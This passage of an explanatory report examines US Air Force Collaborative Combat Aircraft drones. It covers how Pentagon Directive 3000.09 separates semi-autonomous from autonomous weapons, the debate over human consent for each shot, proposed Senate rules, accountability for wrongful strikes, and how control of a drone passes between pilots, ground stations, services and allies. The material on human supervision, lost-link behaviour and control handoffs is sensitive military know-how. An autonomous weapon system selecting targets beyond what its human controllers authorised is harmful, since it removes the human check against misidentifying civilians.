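| The pilot picks one target | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| The pilot authorises a named group | The pilot selects the group; the software chooses the order | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| The CCA picks targets inside an approved area | The software | Autonomous, even if a pilot supervises | Required |
| The CCA fires at an incoming missile | The software | Autonomous | Exempt if an operator supervises; otherwise required |

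In the first case, an F-22 pilot marks one enemy aircraft and consents to a shot. The CCA can then fly into position, choose the moment and fire without further input from the pilot.

In the second case, the pilot authorises an attack on four enemy fighters that are flying together, and the CCA decides which to attack first. This stays semi-autonomous only while the CCA can distinguish those four from other aircraft. If its radar loses a fighter flying at 300 metres per second for 40 seconds, the fighter could be anywhere within 12 kilometres of its last known position, and the next aircraft the radar finds may be a different one. The CCA should then request authorisation again. The pilot's order also has to specify a particular group. An order to attack any fighter that crosses a line leaves the software to decide which aircraft qualify, which is much closer to the third case.

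In the third case, a commander approves a box of airspace for ten minutes and lets the CCA attack enemy fighters inside it. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but the software selects the specific target. The directive allows this if the design passes both reviews.

The fourth case depends on how the CCA defends itself. Shooting down the missile counts as engaging a target, while turning away or dropping flares does not. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would cover shooting down the missile as long as an operator can intervene. A CCA designed to keep firing after jamming has cut off its operator would probably need the full review. So would one that fires back at the crewed fighter that launched the missile, since the exemption covers only objects, not people. The Air Force has not described a missile-defence weapon for Increment 1, so those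 aircraft are more likely to turn away or use decoys.

A weapon's category depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone uses the function. If a supplier added an area-attack mode in a software update, the CCA would become an autonomous weapon system even if every squadron left the mode switched off. Somebody therefore has to check whether each new version changes the aircraft's category, as well as whether it is airworthy.

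Air Force press releases use "semi-autonomous" more loosely than the directive does. The service's February 2026 announcement of "semi-autonomous flight testing" for both prototypes described how they flew. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft. A CCA could take off, patrol and land by itself while carrying only semi-autonomous weapons, and a drone flown by a human could carry a missile that selects its own targets.

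### What Air Force leaders have said about CCA

The Air Force's July statement that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" would, in the directive's terms, rule out the third case. General White's remark that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" is harder to classify. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the parameters are a target or a named group, but autonomous if they are a box of airspace and a type of aircraft. The Air Force has not published a list of the parameters a pilot may set, which would clarify who decides to fire more than either statement does.

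Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary until January 2025, was more willing to let machines decide. He told a defence forum in December 2023 that a side with a human in the loop would lose to one without, because the machine is much faster. After riding in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew mock dogfights, he told the Associated Press in May 2024 that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said that humans would always have oversight. The service's leaders have therefore not treated human consent for every shot as a fixed principle, and a later secretary could return to Kendall's view.

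### Consent for every release

A good practical argument for the current Air Force position is that, in the long-range combat Increment 1 is meant for, there is often time to ask a human before firing. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 3.6 kilometres during a six-second check. That is under 7% of a 55-kilometre gap, but more than half of a 6-kilometre one.

Consent also guards against mistaken identity, which can be common even when the software is accurate. Suppose the software classifies 99% of aircraft correctly and one of the 20 aircraft in an area is hostile. On average it will label 0.99 hostile aircraft and 0.19 harmless ones as hostile, so about one "hostile" label in six is wrong. If ten of the 20 are hostile, only one label in 100 is wrong. The same software is much more dangerous in crowded airspace at the start of a crisis than in the middle of an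 air battle. A pilot may know things the CCA's sensors cannot detect, such as a radio call from a lost airliner.

Every copy of the software will also tend to make the same mistake. If a new version misidentifies a certain kind of transport aircraft, asking a human before each weapons release gives someone a chance to notice the error after the first case, before other CCA repeat it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He also said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, so he might drop his objection as the technology improves. His objection is only indirectly relevant to CCA, since the Pentagon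 is not publicly known to use any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

The weakness of this position is that automation bias can turn consent into a formality.

### Permission in advance

Kendall's side can reply that if a human must consent to every shot, the enemy can keep a CCA from firing by jamming its radio link. Jamming might stop a whole group of CCAs at once, leaving the crewed fighters that rely on them to face the enemy alone.

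Supporters can also point out that armed forces have delegated this kind of decision for decades. Some ships carry guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew could not approve each shot in time. A commander decides when to switch them on. Similarly, a commander could approve an area, a time limit and a type of target for a CCA, and a pilot could watch and step in. The US government also argued on humanitarian grounds, in a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

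Jamming is the best argument for this position, but it also removes one of the position's safeguards, because a pilot who can't send consent probably can't send an order to stop either. That leaves only the commander's original permission, which becomes less reliable as time passes. An airliner at 450 knots covers 75 nautical miles in ten minutes, so one that was 70 nautical miles from the box when the commander gave permission could be inside it before a ten-minute permission expired.

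The two sides are closer on jamming than they first appear. If a pilot selects four enemy fighters and then loses contact, the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon still attack those four, but not select others. Requiring the pilot's consent for every target therefore doesn't disarm a CCA when the link fails, as long as the pilot consented beforehand. The two sides disagree mainly about enemies that appear after contact is lost. Letting the CCA attack them keeps it useful in a long fight, but the human who set its limits won't know about them.

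### Two mistaken shootings

Two accidents show how a human decision to fire can go wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the operators had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

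People misread the machine's correct information in the first accident and accepted its wrong answer in the second. Both cases are good evidence that asking a human is a weak safeguard when the human is hurried and has nothing to compare the machine's answer with, but neither proves that a machine should or should not decide alone.

A pilot's consent to a CCA's weapons release is most useful when the pilot has information from a source other than the CCA. If the display only repeats the CCA's label for the target, the pilot has little chance of catching an error. A track from the F-22's radar, or an identification from another aircraft, gives the pilot something to check the label against. If the Air Force wanted consent to be meaningful, it would specify what the pilot must see before consenting, as well as requiring the consent message.

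### Limits in law

A third group thinks neither arrangement is safe while it depends on policy. Officials can rewrite the directive, as NSPM-11 ordered them to do in three months. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and outsiders can seldom check what happens. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether CCA have gone through the review or needed to.

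Some evidence suggests that internal rules are not enough. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors, in which Pentagon officials said that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, so this does not show that anyone has broken it. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, and loose compliance with the guidelines is a reason to check compliance with the directive.

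Limits set by suppliers have not lasted either. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, shares the worry about a hasty rewrite. In a letter of 12 June 2026, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in a country where an accident happened, and that an enemy might therefore trick a badly tested weapon into causing one. This matters for CCA because the Air Force plans to fly them from scattered bases that allies may own. The letter asks for safeguards and explanations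 but does not call for a ban or a treaty.

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that machines can tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It would limit the targets, duration and area of operation of other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. Such a treaty might not affect the first two CCA cases and might allow defence against missiles, but it could rule out a CCA that hunts crewed fighters by itself.

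The United States does not support a ban. The main talks, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, work by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty. Verification would also be difficult, because the same CCA could fall into the second case or the third depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which from the airframe. Supporters of a ban can answer that a law is still worth having even if some people break it, and that a country can bind its own forces without waiting for its rivals.

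### What Congress has done

Congress has so far relied on disclosure. Besides the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, an act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The act for fiscal year 2026 added notification of any waiver, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's most important AI provisions. Members can respond to a notification by asking questions or cutting funds, but the notification itself doesn't stop the waiver. The rule may never apply to Increment 1, which would not need the review if it carries only semi-autonomous weapons.

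The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go much further in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association reports that it would write the directive's review process into law and require covered systems to have:

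- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

It would also create a repository for failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

These rules would not guarantee a human decision before each shot. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Making rules legally binding is a separate aim from requiring human consent, and a country can do either without the other. The bill could also leave the jamming problem open. If a CCA's stop button works only over a radio link, lawmakers or officials would have to decide whether it counts as a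 way to intervene when the link is down.

Enforcement would depend partly on DOT&E, which would have to show that covered systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill met opposition over the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July, and on 22 July the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voting law. At that point the committee's weapons rules had no legal force, and they would gain it only if they remained in the bill after negotiations between the two chambers and the president signed it.

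### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose a CCA shoots down an airliner. If a pilot selected the target, investigators can start with the pilot. If the CCA selected it inside an approved area, they have to consider the commander who set the area, the pilot who was supervising, the company that trained the software and the officials who approved the design. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

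Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap, but part of it already exists because, under the law of war, an honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a crime, whether a person or a machine identified the target. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the cruiser's combat system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case because the shooting happened in combat. A software supplier would probably use the same defence.

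Requiring a person to consent to every weapons release makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it may be the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A pilot who had only six seconds and one symbol on a screen to decide with could be blamed in this way.

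Records would help assign responsibility more fairly. The recorded A-GRA messages could show when consent arrived, and under the Senate text the records would also include the reasons for the selection. Before each mission, the Air Force could also name the officer responsible for the area, the time limit and the permitted targets. That officer would have a personal reason to ask how well the software can tell an airliner from a bomber.

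## How control passes between pilots, ground stations and services

Investigators can trace a shot to the person who authorised it only if they know who controlled the CCA at the time. Control may pass from one person to another several times in one sortie. A ground crew launches the aircraft, a fighter pilot directs it during the mission, and the crew takes back control for landing. If an enemy shoots the pilot down, somebody else has to take over an aircraft that is already in a fight.

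### The steps of a transfer

A careful transfer takes six steps. This sequence follows general engineering practice for uncrewed vehicles, and A-GRA's messages may divide the work differently.

1. The new controller requests a particular aircraft and lists the functions it wants to control.
2. The aircraft checks the requester's identity and whether the mission plan allows that controller to have those functions.
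3. The aircraft sends its position, fuel, weapons and faults, along with its current task, forbidden zones and any targets the old controller has selected.
4. The new controller confirms that this information has arrived and accepts control.
5. The old controller releases the aircraft.
6. The aircraft tells both controllers who is now in charge.

The old controller stays responsible until step 6. If a ground crew instead gave up control as soon as an F-22 pilot asked for it, and the pilot's acceptance was then lost, the crew would think the pilot was controlling the CCA while the pilot was still waiting to take over.

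The aircraft should keep the official record of who controls it, because it takes part in every transfer. It can number each period of control, such as 1 for the ground crew's and 2 for the F-22 pilot's, and reject any order that carries an old number.

JAUS, a general robotics standard, settles competing requests for control by level of authority. According to OpenJAUS's *RequestControl*, each request carries an authority code, and a component obeys only its current controller unless one with higher authority takes over. But the controller with higher authority may know less about the fight. For example, a ground commander could take a CCA from a pilot while the aircraft is evading a missile.

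Control of a CCA's flight path, sensors and weapons can pass separately between controllers. NATO's older drone standard, STANAG 4586, distinguishes control of a drone's payload from control of its flight, and treats launch and recovery as a further level of control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer* names the E-7, a radar aircraft that manages air battles, as a possible CCA controller. An E-7 crew might steer a CCA's radar while an F-22 pilot sets its patrol and decides on weapons. If the pilot turned the CCA west, its radar could no longer cover the east for the E-7 crew, so the mission plan would have to specify whose request takes priority.

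### A sortie that loses its pilot

In this invented sortie, each controller's equipment sends the CCA a short renewal message every two seconds. The CCA treats control as lapsed after ten seconds without one.

| Time after take-off | Event | Flight path | Sensors | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | The CCA takes off | Ground crew | Ground crew | Locked |
| 12 min | Two aircraft take over | F-22 lead | E-7 | F-22 lead |
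| 40 min | An enemy shoots down the lead | F-22 lead, on the CCA's record | E-7 | F-22 lead, on the CCA's record |
| 40 min 10 s | The lead's control lapses | Nobody | E-7 | Nobody |
| 40 min 33 s | The second F-22 takes over | F-22 wingman | E-7 | F-22 wingman |
| 75 min | The CCA nears its base | Ground crew | Ground crew | Locked |

The first transfer goes through all six steps. In the second, the lead is no longer there to release the aircraft, so the ten-second limit replaces step 5. The CCA then signals that it needs a controller, and the wingman requests control. Nobody has directed the aircraft's flight for 33 seconds, during which it has covered almost 10 kilometres at 300 metres per second.

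The wingman also needs to know which targets the lead had selected, since Directive 3000.09 would let the CCA go on attacking those.

Now suppose the lead is alive and has only lost the radio link. Two minutes later the link returns, and the lead, who has not noticed the interruption, orders a turn to the west. The CCA rejects the order because it carries the number of an earlier period of control, 2, and replies that the wingman now holds number 3. If periods of control were not numbered, the CCA might obey the lead and then the wingman, while each pilot believed they had control of the aircraft.

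The lead's display should also warn the pilot before the CCA becomes available to anyone else. To do this, it can count ten seconds from when it sent the last renewal that the CCA acknowledged. The CCA starts its own count when a renewal arrives, which is slightly later, so the display's count ends first. If jamming blocks only the CCA's replies, the lead's renewals still get through. The display therefore has to stop sending them once it declares control lost, or the CCA will stay reserved for a pilot who thinks control is lost.

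Extra acknowledgements cannot replace the time limit, which works even if no message arrives. Over an unreliable link, no exchange of messages can make both sides certain that they agree, because the last message may have been lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

A longer limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the CCA's reaction to a real loss. If each renewal independently has a one-in-five chance of getting lost, five in a row will be lost about once in a two-hour sortie, and the CCA will drop a pilot who is still there. A 20-second limit reduces this to about once in 3,400 sorties, but the CCA then flies 6 kilometres before it reacts to a real loss, instead of 3. Jamming tends to destroy many messages in a row, so false alarms would be more common in combat than calculated here.

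The wingman and the ground crew might also answer the CCA's announcement in the same second. An order of succession in the mission plan would determine which of them took control. The CCA would accept the wingman and tell the ground crew that the wingman had control.

### What the aircraft does with nobody in control

Planners set a CCA's lost-link behaviour before take-off. The mission autonomy is still working in this case, unlike in the earlier example of a software crash, but it has nobody to take orders from. A plan for the patrol might have three stages:

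- For the first three minutes, continue the patrol, select no new targets and keep asking for a controller.
- After that, fly to a meeting point where other aircraft can reach it by radio.
- When only enough fuel remains for the trip home, return by a stored route and land.

An enemy who learned these rules could clear the patrol with three minutes of jamming. The planners could instead let the CCA finish its full 45 minutes, but it would then miss any later order to move, such as one to leave airspace that a friendly ship was about to fire missiles through. The route home also needs care, because a CCA that flew straight back could lead the enemy to a hidden base.

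The best choice depends on the task. A CCA guarding a tanker might do the most good by staying, while one scouting ahead with its radar off might as well leave. The Air Force has not announced what the Increment 1 aircraft will do.

### What the F-22 flights showed

The tablet test of 21 October 2025 was the first of the publicised F-22 flights. TWZ reports that General Atomics paid for the mock mission, which the aircraft flew over the Nevada Test and Training Range. According to GA-ASI (2025), the General Atomics company that makes the MQ-20, each aircraft carried a Pantera radio running the BANSHEE datalink, both made by L3Harris.

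GA-ASI (2026) announced another flight with an F-22 and an MQ-20 on 23 February 2026, this time from Edwards Air Force Base. Autonodyne (2026), which makes the tablet software, Bashi, dates the flight to 13 February. The pilot used Bashi to order tactical manoeuvres as well as the patrol, waypoint changes and engagement described earlier. A tactical datalink carried the messages. GA-ASI's announcement omits what the ground crew controlled and how far apart the aircraft were. The crew probably handled take-off and landing, and could probably have taken back control of the MQ-20 in an emergency.

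In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A. D'Urso reports that the aircraft's software turned the pilot's directives into what the Air Force called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had already tested control from a fighter in simulations and on the aircraft itself.

Taxi and take-off probably stayed with the ground crew in October too. Anduril said in April that its ground station, Menace-T, had handled both for the YFQ-44A. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the station consists of a rugged laptop and two portable cases, and it can also give the aircraft tasks in flight. A ground crew and an F-22 pilot can therefore send the same kinds of orders, which makes it more important to settle whose orders the CCA follows.

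These flights are good evidence that a fighter pilot can direct an uncrewed jet, but weak evidence about transfers of control, because in each one a single fighter directed a single drone in a planned test. A wingman who takes over a CCA in the middle of a fight has a harder job. The companies also don't say how many commands failed or had to be repeated.

The Air Force is developing ground stations separately. In the summer of 2026, five companies brought portable prototypes to an Air National Guard base in Ohio. Testers measured the equipment's weight and how long it took to power up, connect and send a command. A spokesperson said the aim was to let "the right operator, with the right permissions" control a CCA. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF Completes Key Prototype Evaluations for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Command and Control* says the chosen system will connect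 directly to production aircraft. The Air Force plans to award a contract in early summer 2027.

Connection time matters most in an emergency. A station that took ten minutes to connect could still bring home a CCA that had lost its pilot, but it would connect too late to help in the fight.

### Radios, keys and closed fighters

The curve of the Earth is one reason a ground crew has to hand over at all. The greatest distance at which two antennas can reach each other directly is roughly

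range in nautical miles = 1.23 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in feet. An antenna on a 30-foot mast can reach a CCA at 30,000 feet from about 220 nautical miles away, but if the CCA descends to 1,000 feet, the range falls to about 46. Two aircraft at 30,000 feet can be 426 miles apart. Hills, weak transmitters and jamming shorten all these ranges.

A satellite can relay messages to an aircraft beyond the horizon. GA-ASI (2026) reports that an MQ-20 used a datalink through low-orbit satellites during a large exercise on 24 February 2026. Another aircraft can also act as a relay, and TWZ reports that an XQ-58 drone has passed messages between F-22s and F-35s, which use different links. A relay extends the range but adds one more thing that can fail or be lost to the enemy.

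The F-22 normally shares data over a link that is hard to intercept or jam but was designed only for F-22s. TWZ considers it very likely that CCA will use this link. That would suit the F-22, but other fighters would need a relay or an extra radio. In the October 2025 flight, both aircraft carried matching radios, which avoided the problem but becomes expensive across a whole fleet.

A common specification does not guarantee compatible radios either. Liu and Noble list test results for five companies' software for a shared datalink, though the datalink may not be meant for CCA. By June 2026, four had each passed between 9 and 13 of the 14 tests, and the fifth company claimed to have passed all 14.

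Differences between UCI dialects could be especially harmful during a transfer of control. If a CCA granted an E-7 "sensors only" control and the translator dropped that limit because it had no equivalent, the E-7 crew would believe they controlled the whole aircraft.

Encryption restricts who can take over. Both sides need matching secret keys, which crews usually load before take-off, so a fighter without the right key cannot take control of a CCA even if its software complies with A-GRA. If every controller shares one key, the CCA can verify that a message came from the group, but not which controller sent it. Checking identity in step 2 therefore requires a separate key or digital signature for each controller. This also makes it easier to block one captured radio without changing everyone's keys.

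Classification can interfere with step 3. A CCA might be avoiding an area because a secret sensor has found a missile battery there. If the new controller is not cleared to know about the sensor, a filter has to remove that information. Removing the whole record would be dangerous, because the new controller might send the CCA over the battery. The filter could instead pass on the forbidden zone without the reason for it.

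Vendor lock is another problem for older fighters. U.S. Air Force slides list CCA control from the F-22 as a notional use for a small open section inside a locked aircraft. The GRACE computing module serves as that open section. Bashi has also directed an MQ-20 from an F-16, according to Autonodyne, and from an F-35, according to GA-ASI. Adding equipment is therefore a practical way to let several types of aircraft control CCAs.

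It is less clear that pilots can use a tablet in combat. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who has flown in a jet with a control tablet, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about the drone. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said tablets were perhaps the fastest way to start experimenting but not necessarily the final answer.

### Borrowing another service's aircraft

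The services began working on shared control well before any CCA flew. In September 2023 Dale White, then a brigadier general, said the Air Force and the Navy would standardise the aircraft architecture, communications links, autonomy architecture and ground-control segments, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023). Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a similar agreement that includes the Marine Corps and covers command and control, communications, autonomy and mission system standards.

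Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, then the Navy's director of air warfare, said he was "very close to getting a signed agreement" for the Navy and the Air Force to control each other's CCA, according to TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*. The Navy had installed its own control station, the MD-5, on three aircraft carriers and planned to use it for every drone it bought. TWZ suggests that a long-range Air Force bomber could pick up CCA launched from a carrier, take them into defended airspace and return them to the Navy on the way out.

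A test on 10 September 2026 showed part of what this would require. The Navy's mission planning system sent objectives, limits and threat information to an MQ-20 in a form that complied with A-GRA, according to Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). General Atomics' own autonomy software then adapted the plan as the scenario changed. The test is evidence that one service's plan can direct software built to the shared standard. But General Atomics supplied the aircraft, the software and the airfield, so no pilot had to take over an aircraft from another service.

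Allies may also share aircraft. *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* (Trimble, 2026) reports that American and Australian pilots will technically be able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28. "Your CCA is my CCA," said Glenn Ferguson, who runs the program at Boeing. An MQ-28 has fired a missile using software and hardware aligned with the American architecture. The firing supports his claim about the interfaces, but it did not involve a change of controller.

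Legal command of a CCA is separate from technical control. Under US law, a combatant commander, such as the head of Indo-Pacific Command, has authority over the forces that all the services assign to that command. The commander can delegate "tactical control", which includes the authority to direct movements for a mission, without transferring the unit. A Navy pilot who borrowed an Air Force CCA would therefore probably act under tactical control held by the joint air commander. The Air Force squadron would still own the aircraft and be responsible for its maintenance and airworthiness.

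This is an inference from ordinary practice, since the services have not published a rule for CCA. It also leaves room for disputes. If the Navy pilot wants to keep the aircraft for ten more minutes and the squadron wants it back, someone must have decided beforehand whose order the CCA will follow.

Australia would normally keep national command of an MQ-28 and lend tactical control to an American commander, perhaps with limits on where the aircraft could go or what it could attack. The aircraft should have those limits in its software, because a pilot who takes control of it in flight may not know about them.

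### Any controller, or only a few

The main argument for letting any qualified controller take any CCA is resilience. TWZ points out that an enemy would have to strike more places to bring down the network. If each controller were out of reach 30% of the time, a CCA with one possible controller would have none available 30% of the time, compared with 9% for a CCA with two and under 1% for a CCA with four. These figures assume that controllers fail independently, but jamming near the CCA could cut off all four at once.

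Open access also makes better use of the fleet. If an F-22 has to leave for fuel, its CCA could spend its remaining hour with an F-35 instead of flying home.

The opposing argument is that each added controller is another source of mistakes and another way in for an intruder. With four controllers there are 12 possible transfers from one to another, and with 20 there are 380. A common standard reduces the work of testing these transfers, but differences in displays, radios and habits will still cause some errors. If an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into each controller, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 4% with four controllers and 18% with 20. Numbered periods of control do not stop an intruder who has valid keys, because that intruder can request a transfer like anyone else.

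On these invented figures, a short list of controllers for each sortie works best. Going from one controller to four nearly eliminates the risk that none can be reached, while going from four to 20 reduces that risk little further and increases exposure. The Air Force could still build every aircraft and fighter to the same standard, then name three or four permitted controllers in each mission plan and load only their keys.

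Permissions could also differ by function. Many controllers might receive a CCA's sensor data, several might direct its flight, and only one or two might be able to consent to a weapons release. The Air Force would then need a secure way to add a controller in flight, in case everyone on the list was lost. Requiring two people to approve the addition would make abuse harder, but it would also take longer when a CCA had just lost its pilot.
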